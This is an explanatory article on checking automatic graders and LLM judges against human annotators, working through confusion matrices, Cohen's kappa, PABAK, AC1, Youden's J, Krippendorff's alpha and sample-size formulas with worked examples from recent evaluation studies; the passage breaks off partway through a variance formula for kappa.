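# Agreement between human annotators and automatic graders in language-model evaluation

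## How a grader is checked against human labels

A grader is any automatic procedure that labels a language model's output, for example as correct, harmful or unsupported by a source. Some graders are a few lines of code that compare an answer with a stored string, and others are trained classifiers. Many are large language models, known as LLM judges, which receive the output and a rubric setting out the criteria for each label, then return a label. To find out how far a grader can stand in for human judgement, evaluators have people label a sample of the same outputs and compare the two sets of labels.

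Medicine has long used the same design. As *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* explains, test accuracy studies compare a medical test with a reference standard. Under the STARD 2015 guideline, researchers should report what the standard was, whether the people reading the tests were masked, and how accurate the test was, with confidence intervals. In language-model evaluation, the grader corresponds to the test and the human labels to the reference standard.

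### Why evaluations use graders, and how graders fail

Human grading is slow and expensive. In a small pilot described in the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues had three administrative assistants score 47 school essays, which took each of them about five hours. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using the same rubric, came closer to the expert scores than the assistants did, and took an estimated one-thousandth or less of the time and money. On 48 biology answers, its advantage over research assistants was too small to distinguish from chance. The human graders in these comparisons were not experts, and the researchers urge benchmark developers to validate their automatic graders against specialists.

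Graders also apply the same procedure to every model. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives this consistency as one reason to use them. It calls for validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

A grader that applies its rule consistently can still make the same error every time. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) describes a model that was asked, yes or no, whether an industrial part was defective, and replied that the object was a nail. The benchmark's string-matching code found no option letter in the reply, so it chose the option with the most similar spelling, "Yes", and scored the answer as correct. On 1,670 stored responses from one model, this rule gave an accuracy of 74%, while a rule that marks unreadable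 answers wrong gave 52%. The choice of rule made no difference for three models that always replied with a clean letter, so nobody would have noticed the problem from their scores alone.

Graders can also reject correct answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's Claude Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. The grader had rejected "96.12" where the answer key had "96.124991…", and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after repairs, but the model was also run with less restrictive software around it, so grading does not account for the whole increase.

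### From rubric to reference label

Suppose a team wants to know how often a chatbot's answers contain a claim that its source documents do not support. An LLM judge flags 480 of 2,000 responses, or 24%, but the true rate may differ because the judge can make mistakes.

The check begins with the rubric. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts working independently should reach the same pass or fail verdict. Vague criteria fail this standard and also make an LLM judge inconsistent. The rubric also has to cover outputs such as refusals and answers that break off halfway. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, work through 100 paired judgements in which either side could answer "cannot assess". Accuracy is 71% if the analyst drops those cases, 70% if they count as failures and 60% if they stay as a third label. The team should settle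 such choices before anyone starts labelling, and give the people and the grader the same rubric, because otherwise a disagreement may only reflect different instructions.

If a team improves the judge's prompt by studying the judge's mistakes, the team needs fresh outputs for the final check. A prompt revised to fix errors on 200 items will look better on those items than on the rest. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives this advice for every part of an evaluation that evaluators tune.

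The team in the example next draws a validation sample, the outputs that both people and the grader label, by choosing 200 of its 2,000 responses at random. Labeling 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses instead would include more of the rare cases, but it would distort the results. In this example, the grader would appear to catch 93% of the unsupported answers when it actually catches 80%, because the unflagged responses, which contain the missed cases, would make up too little of the sample. An analyst can correct the distortion by weighting each item according to its chance of selection.

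The sample's coverage matters as well as its randomness. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in AI agents, checked its judge on 300 answers, 50 from each of six subsets, but all came from one model, GPT-5.2, so the check gives no direct evidence of how the judge handles another model's style. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) used a broader sample in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, a study of how 14 models reply when a user disputes an answer. An LLM judge graded 32,340 replies, and an expert labeled 320 of them, selected at random within strata that covered models, topics and types of challenge.

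At least two people should then label the outputs, independently and without seeing the grader's verdict. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered study in which 410 crowdworkers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes. Some worked unaided, while others saw a language model's suggested tags and were free to reject them. GPT-4's average F1 score (which combines missed and wrongly added tags, with a maximum of 1) was 0.47 against the unaided majority and 0.79 against people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions, although its tags were the same in both comparisons. One theme went from 4 occurrences in the human labels to 19. The task was deliberately ambiguous and the annotators were not specialists, so experts with a clearer rubric might be influenced less, but a team that shows its annotators the verdict can't tell how much it influenced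 them.

In medicine, *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* also recommends that researchers state whether the people who interpreted the reference standard were blind to the AI model's output, because knowing the output could influence their interpretation.

Annotators should not see the name of the model that wrote the response either. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, participants gave higher empathy ratings to medical replies they believed a physician had written, regardless of who actually wrote them. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, advice labeled "human" scored slightly higher for empathy and reliability than advice labeled "AI", but not for comprehensibility. Both studies compare people with machines, so we can only guess whether the names of two rival models would sway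 annotators as much, but hiding the names takes almost no effort.

After annotators label the items independently, the team chooses a reference label for each item and scores the grader against it. The team can take a majority vote, have the annotators discuss their disagreements, or send the disputed items to a third person. Alnasser and colleagues used their first expert's labels as the reference and had a second expert relabel 100 items without seeing the labels from the first expert or the judge. The original labels are worth keeping whatever the method, because agreement after a discussion doesn't show that the annotators agreed beforehand. If a reference label is wrong, the grader's correct label counts as an error.

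### The confusion matrix

The team can now count how often each reference label occurs with each grader label. The table of these counts is the confusion matrix. Here, "positive" means that a response contains an unsupported claim.

| Reference label | Grader flags | Grader does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | 32 true positives | 8 false negatives | 40 |
| No unsupported claim | 16 false positives | 144 true negatives | 160 |
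| Total | 48 | 152 | 200 |

All the basic rates come from these four counts:

- Accuracy is the share of items on which the two labels match: (32 + 144) / 200 = 0.88.
- Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are positive: 32 / 48 = 0.67.
- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of positive responses that the grader flags: 32 / 40 = 0.80.
- Specificity is the share of negative responses that the grader leaves unflagged: 144 / 160 = 0.90.
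- Youden's J is recall plus specificity minus one: 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.70. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that flags at random has a J of 0.

Many reports also give Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance.

A grader that never flagged anything would still have an accuracy of 0.80 here, because 160 of the 200 responses are negative, but its J would be zero. Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error is more common. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that accuracy, like kappa, stays the same if the two error counts are swapped. If the judge had missed 16 responses and wrongly flagged 8, accuracy would still be 0.88, but recall would drop to 0.67 and precision would rise to 0.80. They therefore recommend publishing the whole matrix, or at least precision and recall.

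A grader's errors can be lopsided. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) used a judge to classify proposed ways of combining two conflicting versions of a program as acceptable or not. Against 292 human labels, the judge had 78.1% accuracy, 100% precision and 64.6% recall. All of its roughly 64 errors were rejections of good solutions. Its acceptance rate is therefore usable as a cautious lower bound on the success rate, but far too low as an estimate of it.

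Precision depends on prevalence, the true share of positive outputs, which is 20% in the example. If only 5% of responses contained an unsupported claim, a grader with the same recall and specificity would have a precision of about 0.30, so most of its flags would be false alarms.

### Three questions behind one number

A sentence such as "the judge agreed with humans 88% of the time" is often used to answer three questions at once: whether people agree with each other, whether the grader agrees with people, and whether the reported rate, or the reported difference between two models, is right.

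Inter-annotator agreement measures only how often human annotators give the same label to the same item, so a grader's agreement with them has to be measured separately. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of search filters on a benchmark of long-term memory, reports both. On a random sample of 100 items, minus a few that lacked a usable label, its two human graders agreed with each other on 92.7% and with the automatic grader on 92.9% and 90.6%. By this measure, the automatic grader matched each person about as often as they matched each other. When the humans and the automatic grader disagreed, however, the humans were stricter in six cases out of seven, and this difference could inflate a reported score. The study's main result held when it replaced automatic labels with human ones where it had them.

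Similar agreement figures can also hide a real difference between a judge and human experts. Alnasser and colleagues graded, among other things, whether a model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim. Judge and expert agreed on 70.9% of items, and the two experts agreed with each other on 69.0%. But on the items where both experts gave the same label, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time, so its errors were not limited to items on which people disagreed. The figure rose to about 85% when the four labels were merged into two, for keeping or dropping the claim. The judge's labels are therefore much more reliable for telling whether a model kept its claim than for telling which of the four labels applies.

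The accuracy of a reported rate is a matter of arithmetic. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from the fact that a grader's flags come from two sources, the positives it catches and the negatives it flags by mistake:

expected share flagged = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

In the example this is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.24, so the judge's 24% is consistent with a true rate of 20%. The judge misses 8 positives in the sample but adds 16 false ones, a net surplus of 8 in 200, or four percentage points. At a true prevalence of 5% the same judge would report 13.5%, and at 50% it would report 45%. At one third the two kinds of error cancel and the reported rate is correct, although the judge still mislabels many individual responses.

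The judge's errors also distort comparisons between models. If two models have true rates of 5% and 50%, the measured gap is 31.5 points instead of 45. When the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the gap shrinks in proportion to Youden's J but keeps its direction. When its recall or specificity differs between the models (differential error), the results can show a gap where none exists. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, Lee and colleagues found that raw LLM judgements can rank models differently from the human votes.

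All these figures come from samples, and another random 200 responses would have given slightly different counts. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. If the sampling were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. Recall in the example is calculated from only 40 positive responses, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.65 to 0.90.

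A confidence interval accounts for sampling error, but it accounts for the grader's mistakes only if the analyst builds them in. The usual interval around the judge's 24%, on 2,000 responses, runs from about 22% to 26%. If the true rate is 20%, it falls outside the interval, and grading more responses would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Lee and colleagues simulated this 10,000 times for each of 21 true rates, using a judge with recall 0.9 and specificity 0.7. The ordinary 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of the rates tested.

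Theory of this kind shows what follows from given error rates, but it cannot be used to determine the rates themselves. Lee and colleagues also assume that the human labels are correct. Experiments such as the one by Schroeder and colleagues can establish that a labelling practice changes the result, though only for the people and tasks tested. Published validation reports show how particular graders performed on real outputs, but each report covers one rubric and one sample and includes only the figures its authors chose to publish.

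## What kappa and related statistics measure

In the example above, the judge's label matched the reference label on 88% of the 200 responses. Some of those matches would have happened even if the judge had ignored the text, because most responses are negative and the judge leaves most responses unflagged. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is meant to discount those chance matches.

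### Deriving kappa from the confusion matrix

The annotators marked 20% of the responses positive and the judge marked 24%. If the judge had assigned the same share of positives at random, both labels would be positive with probability 0.20 × 0.24 = 0.048 and both negative with probability 0.80 × 0.76 = 0.608. Chance agreement is therefore 0.048 + 0.608 = 0.656. About 131 of the 200 responses would match by chance, and 176 actually matched.

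Perfect agreement is 1, so the most that any judge could add to chance agreement is 1 − 0.656 = 0.344. This judge added 0.88 − 0.656 = 0.224. Kappa is the ratio of the two:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = 0.224 / 0.344 = 0.65

A kappa of 1 means that the labels always match, 0 means that they match as often as unrelated labels would, and a negative value means that they match less often than that. A judge that never flagged anything would score 0, because the agreement expected by chance would equal its accuracy.

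"Chance" is a hypothetical baseline, and nobody in the example is guessing. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two labellers who use each label as often as the real ones did, but whose labels are independent of each other. Much of the argument about kappa concerns whether this comparison is sensible.

### How prevalence changes kappa

The table keeps the judge's recall at 0.80 and its specificity at 0.90, and changes only the share of responses that are truly positive.

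| Prevalence | Accuracy | Chance agreement | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Kappa falls by more than two thirds, although the judge's error rates on positive and negative responses are unchanged and its accuracy rises slightly. Kappa's numerator, agreement above chance, equals 2 × J × prevalence × (1 − prevalence), where J is Youden's J, here 0.70. When prevalence drops from 50% to 2%, the numerator shrinks by a factor of about 13, but the denominator by a factor of only about 4.

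Whether this is a defect depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, describe kappa as directly analogous to the intraclass correlation coefficient, which measures how much of the variation in a set of measurements comes from real differences between the things measured. When nearly all the responses are alike, there is little real variation, so the same error rates account for a larger share of the total. At 2% prevalence, the judge flags 114 responses in every 1,000, of which 98 are false alarms. A low kappa is therefore useful to someone who plans to read the flagged responses, but it does not show that the judge has become worse at its task.

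A kappa value is specific to the mix of outputs on which it was measured. A team might validate its judge on a sample with equal numbers of positives and negatives and report a kappa of 0.70, then run the judge on ordinary traffic, where kappa would be 0.21.

### High agreement with a low kappa

Feinstein and Cicchetti pointed out in 1990 that two labellers can agree on almost everything and still have a kappa near zero. *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* starts from their work and studies how kappa behaves in two-by-two tables.

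In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), a language model annotated traces, the step-by-step records of AI agents working on scientific problems. It labelled each step, for example as a hypothesis or a test, and the links between steps. Three domain experts independently reviewed the annotations on 25 traces. They agreed on 92.6% of 2,492 paired verdicts, but kappa was only 0.067, and it was below zero in four of the six pairwise comparisons.

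Judging from the published percentages, one expert in one of those comparisons rejected about 39 of the model's step labels and another rejected about 4. They disagreed on about 43 labels, the sum of the two, so it seems that they never rejected the same label and agreed only on labels that both accepted.

One expert rejected only 4 labels, so two experts rejecting labels at random would share about 0.3 rejections on average. An overlap of zero is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't prove that the experts had different ideas of what an error is. The review is decent evidence that these experts found few errors in the annotations, but whichever coefficient is used, it contains almost no information about whether they would pick out the same errors.

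### Two remedies and what they reward

Ríos-García and colleagues regard kappa as deflated by the skewed labels and also report the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which was 0.853. For two labels, PABAK fixes chance agreement at one half whatever the labellers' rates, which gives

PABAK = 2 × observed agreement − 1

PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale. An agreement of 92.6% always becomes about 0.85, so a reader who already has the percentage learns nothing more from PABAK.

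The other common remedy, AC1, involves a different theory of chance. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that labellers guess on only some items and know the right answer on the rest. A guess is like a coin flip between the two labels, so when at least one labeller guesses, the two match half the time. Nobody can observe how often labellers guess. Gwet approximates it by 4π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two labellers' positive rates. The expression is 1 when labels split evenly and approaches 0 as one label takes over. Half of it is the chance agreement:

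AC1 = (observed agreement − 2π(1 − π)) / (1 − 2π(1 − π))

In the running example π is 0.22, chance agreement is 0.343 and AC1 is 0.82, against a kappa of 0.65.

Gwet's objection to kappa is that it can be low when one label is rare, even if the labellers agree on most items. Suppose two labellers are each right 95% of the time, on positives and negatives alike, and make their errors independently. They agree on 90.5% of items at any prevalence, but their kappa falls from 0.81 when half the items are positive to 0.25 when 2% are. Gwet's alternative, AC1, rises from 0.81 to 0.89 over the same change in prevalence.

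AC1 is calculated as if lopsided labels meant that the labellers were confident, but a bored annotator who marks everything "fine" or a grader that rarely flags anything also produces lopsided labels. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that the chance term in AC1 cannot exceed 0.5, even if some labellers classify at random. The next table compares the judge from the running example with a useless one that never flags a response, both at 2% prevalence.

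| Measure | Judge with recall 0.80 and specificity 0.90 | Judge that never flags |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Kappa | 0.21 | 0 |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0 |

Both remedies give the useless judge the higher score. Gwet's illustration of the paradox has the same weakness. Two raters classified 125 people as having or lacking a trait and agreed on 118 (94.4%), all of whom they classified as having it. Each rater classified a few people as lacking the trait, but never the same person. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03, which Gwet considers contrary to intuition, while AC1 is 0.94.

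Some recent evaluations have adopted these remedies. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) had annotators compare 200 pairs of answers that differed in how they displayed their citations. Because the labels were skewed, the paper reports PABAK (0.84) and AC1 (0.92) in place of kappa. The annotators agreed on 184 pairs (92%), and in 183 of those they judged the two answers equivalent. This result supports using the pairs as examples of equivalent answers, as the paper does, but it would be weak evidence that people can reliably identify pairs that are not equivalent.

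The choice between kappa and AC1 matters much less when the labels are more evenly spread. Two experts who checked machine-written medical conclusions for *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) agreed on 69% of 129 judgements about factual precision, with a kappa of 0.519 and an AC1 of 0.545. A wide gap between the two statistics is mostly a sign that one label dominates. In that case, it is more useful to count how many items at least one labeller marked as the rare class, and how many of those both marked.

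### Ordered labels and more than two labellers

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally, which makes little sense for a rating from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa, which Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, trace to a 1968 paper by Cohen, gives larger disagreements larger penalties:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

Weighted kappa usually penalizes a disagreement in proportion to the distance between the two ratings (linear weights) or the square of that distance (quadratic weights). On a five-point scale, a one-step disagreement receives a quarter of the maximum penalty under linear weights and a sixteenth under quadratic weights.

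The choice of weights can change kappa a great deal. Landis and Koch reanalysed data from two neurologists who each sorted 149 Winnipeg patients into four ordered classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for 43% of the patients. Calculated from the published table, kappa is 0.21 unweighted, 0.38 with linear weights and 0.52 with quadratic weights. Kappa rises with weighting because 64 of the 85 disagreements were between neighbouring classes. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the weighting scheme is reported.

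Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, used simulations to argue that weighted kappa is the appropriate statistic for two raters on an ordinal scale. Weighted kappa still has kappa's problem with skewed ratings, so Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, chose AC2, the weighted version of AC1. Two tax lawyers rated a language model's summaries of court decisions from 1 to 5, and most of the ratings were close to 5. The lawyers gave the same rating 64.3% of the time on whether the model had stated a legal issue at the right level of generality, and AC2 was 0.93. AC2 was high largely because quadratic weights count a one-point difference as nearly full agreement, and because AC2 subtracts little for chance when most ratings are near the top of the scale.

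Merging labels also changes kappa. According to the teaching notes *Measurement in Health and Disease*, merging adjacent labels on an ordered scale tends to raise kappa, while merging labels tends to lower it if the wrong labels don't depend on the true one. So kappas for four labels and for two are not directly comparable, even when they come from the same annotations.

With more than two labellers, the choice depends mainly on who labelled what.

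| Statistic | Labellers | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | The same two on every item | Unordered |
| Weighted kappa | The same two on every item | Ordered |
| Fleiss' kappa | An equal number on every item, not necessarily the same people | Unordered |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number, with gaps allowed | Unordered, ordered or numerical |

Fleiss' kappa measures observed agreement as the share of labeller pairs who agree on each item, averaged over all items. For chance agreement, it pools everyone's labels and adds up the squared share of each category. With two labellers, this gives Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, because pooling assumes that both labellers have the same underlying rates. In the running example, pi and Cohen's kappa differ by about 0.001.

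Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha lets the analyst choose how to measure disagreement, so one formula covers categories, ranks and numbers. It also works when each annotator has labelled only part of the data. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of how language models structure their reasoning, four annotators shared the work, with two labelling each trace. Cohen's kappa would have required a separate calculation for each pair of annotators, but alpha could be calculated from all the labels together, and it was above 0.8. For yes-or-no labels with nothing missing, Rao and Callison-Burch show that alpha and Fleiss' kappa are the same apart from a tiny correction for sample size, and they advise reporting only one.

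### Where "substantial agreement" comes from

Papers often describe kappa values in words, usually with the scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977: below 0 is "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect".

Landis and Koch called these bands "clearly arbitrary". They wanted consistent wording and offered the bands as benchmarks for discussing one example, the multiple sclerosis diagnoses. In that example, the two neurologists' agreement on the Winnipeg patients is on the border of "slight" and "fair" with unweighted kappa, but "moderate" with quadratic weights. In the running example, the judge's agreement drops from "substantial" to "fair" when positives become rare.

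*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of statistics notes, gives a slightly different scale from Altman (1991), in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "good", and notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. That seems right, since a kappa of 0.65 could be high enough for detecting a 30-point difference between two models but much too low for deciding which individual users to ban.

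The Landis and Koch labels become still less reliable when authors apply them to coefficients other than kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, so the Landis and Koch bands are inappropriate for AC1. Even so, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses AC1 as its main chance-corrected measure and calls agreement on its two yes-or-no questions "almost perfect", while acknowledging a large gap between AC1 and kappa. In that study, 45 scientists assessed the criticisms in human and AI reviews of published papers. Ríos-García and colleagues likewise describe their PABAK of 0.853 as "substantial", although their kappa would count as "slight".

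### Five names for one coefficient

Rao and Callison-Burch show that on yes-or-no labels, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all the same number. Validation reports sometimes list several of these beside kappa, but together they provide no more evidence than one of them would.

Phi, also called the Matthews coefficient, is Pearson's correlation between two variables that each have two values. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks. When each variable has only two values, ranking replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, which leaves the correlation unchanged, so Spearman's coefficient equals phi.

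Kendall's tau-b compares the number of response pairs that two labellers put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. A true positive and a true negative form a pair in the same order, and the running example has 32 × 144 = 4,608 of these. A false positive and a false negative form a pair in opposite orders, and there are 16 × 8 = 128 of these. Tau-b divides the difference, 4,480, by the square root of the product of two counts, the pairs that the reference label separates (40 × 160) and the pairs that the judge separates (48 × 152). The result is 0.656, exactly the value of phi.

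Kappa and Youden's J are built from the same 4,480 and differ only in what they divide it by:

- J divides by reference positives × reference negatives: 40 × 160 = 6,400, giving 0.70.
- Phi divides by the geometric mean of 48 × 160 and 40 × 152, which is about 6,833, giving 0.656.
- Kappa divides by the ordinary average of those same two products, 6,880, giving 0.651.

An arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean of the same numbers, so kappa cannot exceed phi for a judge that does better than chance. Kappa and phi are equal only when the judge and the human annotators have the same positive rate, and J then equals them too. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend reporting kappa alongside phi, because the gap between the two statistics reflects how far the judge's positive rate is from the human rate.

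The gap between phi and kappa is a rather weak sign of drift, though. Suppose the judge still makes 24 errors, but all of them are false positives, so it flags 32% of responses where people flag 20%. Phi is then 0.73 and kappa 0.69, a gap of less than 0.04 for a drift of 12 percentage points. Oddly, both are higher than the 0.625 that each takes when the errors are split evenly between false positives and false negatives. Reporting the two positive rates side by side shows drift more clearly.

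### Abstentions and pooled criteria

The identities hold only for two labels. If a judge can also answer "cannot assess", the five coefficients diverge, and the analyst has to decide how to treat that answer. In the table of 100 judgements that the previous section used for accuracy, kappa is 0.42 with the abstentions dropped, 0.39 with them counted as failures and 0.37 with them kept as a separate label.

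Rao and Callison-Burch argue that these numbers measure different things. Dropping abstentions measures performance on the 70 cases where both the person and the judge gave a verdict. Those cases may well be easier, so the figure describes the judge in general only if abstentions are unrelated to difficulty. Counting abstentions as failures treats abstaining the same as wrongly failing the response. Keeping three labels credits the judge for marking the same cases as unassessable that the annotators did, but the analyst must then decide whether confusing "met" with "cannot assess" is as bad as confusing "met" with "not met". They recommend reporting the share of cases covered together with the agreement on them.

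A similar ambiguity arises when a rubric has several criteria. Suppose a judge checks 100 responses against two criteria. Half the responses meet the first, and the judge makes two false positives and two false negatives, for a kappa of 0.92. Only five responses meet the second, and the judge identifies one of them and wrongly passes four others, for a kappa of 0.16. Kappa is 0.85 if the analyst pools all 200 decisions, but 0.54 if the analyst averages the two criteria. The pooled figure hides the judge's almost complete failure on the rare criterion. The analyst can also combine each response's verdicts into a single pass or fail and calculate agreement on that, but the result then depends on the pass rule. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest reporting all three levels for a rubric with more than a handful of criteria.

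### Which statistic should choose a grader

In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that kappa is the wrong criterion for choosing among candidate judges. They say kappa was made to measure consistency between two raters, whereas a team choosing a judge wants accuracy against the truth, and that correcting for chance has no purpose when the truth is known. They also object that kappa changes with prevalence.

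Their alternative is Youden's J. Evaluations are usually for comparing models, and J sets how much of a true difference survives when a judge's error rates are the same for every model:

measured difference = (recall − false-positive rate) × true difference = J × true difference

The relation holds at any prevalence. Collot and colleagues prefer to report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. It equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

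One of their examples has 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which violate a safety policy. The table below shows kappa calculated from their counts.

| | Recall | Specificity | Precision | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa | J | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 19.6% |
| Judge B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 11.6% |

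Accuracy, F1 and kappa favour judge B, while J and balanced accuracy favour judge A. Collot and colleagues call A the correct choice, and it does preserve more of a true difference between models (61%, against 49% for B). But if a team reported the violation rate itself without correction, A's figure would be further from the true 8.3% than B's.

They also ran a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, each with three candidate judges and five models whose true violation rates lay between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best one in 75.2% of scenarios, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes), 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for ordinary F1. Choosing by balanced accuracy also gave the smallest average loss in ranking accuracy, 0.033 compared with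 0.067 for accuracy.

The order of these results is plausible, but the margins may not hold for real judges. The simulation drew recall and false-positive rate independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so about half of the simulated judges were worse than chance and would tend to rank models backwards. Balanced accuracy detects such judges well, but few teams would consider using one. The simulation also left out kappa and phi, so it doesn't directly show whether J is better than either.

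J is also limited as a guide to detecting differences between models, because it measures how much of a true gap remains in a judge's results but ignores how noisy those results are. In another of Collot and colleagues' examples, one judge has a recall of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975, while a second has a recall of 0.20 and no false positives. J is higher for the first judge, at 0.225 compared with 0.20. Suppose that each judge compares two models with true rates of 10% and 20%, on 1,000 responses per model. The first judge would show an expected gap of 2.25 points with a standard error of about 1.05. The second would show a clearer difference, with an expected gap of 2.0 points and a standard error of about 0.76. The first judge would need about 50% more responses to match it.

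For small differences around a given prevalence, the ratio of gap to noise is proportional to phi, which is 0.35 for the judge with the higher J and 0.41 for the other. In the 8.3% case, phi is about 0.42 or 0.43 for both judges, so neither has much of an advantage. Collot and colleagues note in their limitations that methods for correcting a judge's errors save labelling only if the judge correlates strongly with the truth. J is the right measure of how far an uncorrected gap will shrink, but phi is more relevant if the team intends to correct for the shrinkage or can't collect many responses. This assumes that the judge's error rates don't differ between the models.

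The argument for J also depends on knowing which labels are correct, and often nobody does. When two annotators label the same responses, either could serve as the reference, and J depends on which one is chosen. In the running example, J is 0.70 with the people as the reference and 0.61 with the judge as the reference, because the 4,480 is then divided by 48 × 152. Kappa is 0.65 either way. This symmetry makes kappa the more natural statistic for agreement between annotators, and for comparing a judge with a single annotator whose labels may be no better than the judge's.

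## How many outputs to label

The number of outputs a team should label depends on which statistic it wants to estimate and how precisely. In the running example, recall uses only 40 of the 200 labels, and specificity uses the other 160. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, observes that studies validating LLM judges typically don't justify their sample sizes, although the calculations take only a few minutes.

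### Recall, specificity and precision

Each of these is a proportion. To get a 95% interval that extends a distance d on either side of a proportion p, a team needs about

labels = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

The formula gives the number of relevant responses needed, which are positives for recall, negatives for specificity and flagged responses for precision. Estimating a recall of 0.80 to within 0.05 takes 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 positives. The team can't tell which responses are positive until it labels them, so it must label about 1,230 random responses at 20% prevalence, or about 12,300 at 2%, to find that many.

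The next table applies the same calculation to the other statistics, with the judge's recall still at 0.80 and its specificity at 0.90. The kappa figures come from a different formula, explained below.

| Statistic | Estimate from 200 responses | 95% interval | Random responses for ±0.05 at 20% prevalence | The same at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.83 to 0.92 | 163 | 141 |
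| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.94 | 174 | 142 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.53 to 0.78 | 1,425 | about 1,630 |
| Kappa | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.78 | about 1,300 | about 3,300 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.90 | 1,230 | 12,300 |

A sample large enough to estimate accuracy can provide almost no information about recall. Estimating precision takes fewer labels than the table suggests, because the team already knows which responses the judge flagged and can label 342 of those directly. The team can't do the same for recall, because the positives the judge missed are scattered among the responses it didn't flag.

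The formula also needs a guess at p, which can come from a pilot. A team without an estimate can use 0.5, the worst case, which requires 385 relevant responses for a margin of 0.05. Halving the margin quadruples the number of responses required.

### Kappa

Kappa is a ratio of two quantities that both vary from sample to sample, so it needs its own standard error. Cantor (1996), in *Sample-Size Calculations for Cohen's Kappa*, starts from a large-sample result that Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published in 1969. The variance of kappa is Q / n, where n is the number of items and

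Q = (A + B − C) / (1 − Pe)⁴

Here Po is observed agreement and Pe is chance agreement. Write pᵢⱼ for the share of items to which the first labeller gives label i and the second gives label j, rᵢ for the first labeller's overall rate of label i, and cᵢ for the second's. Then:

- A is the sum of pᵢᵢ × [(1 − Pe) − (rᵢ + cᵢ)(1 − Po)]² over the labels.
- B is (1 − Po)² times the sum of pᵢⱼ × (cᵢ + rⱼ)² over the cells where the two labels differ.
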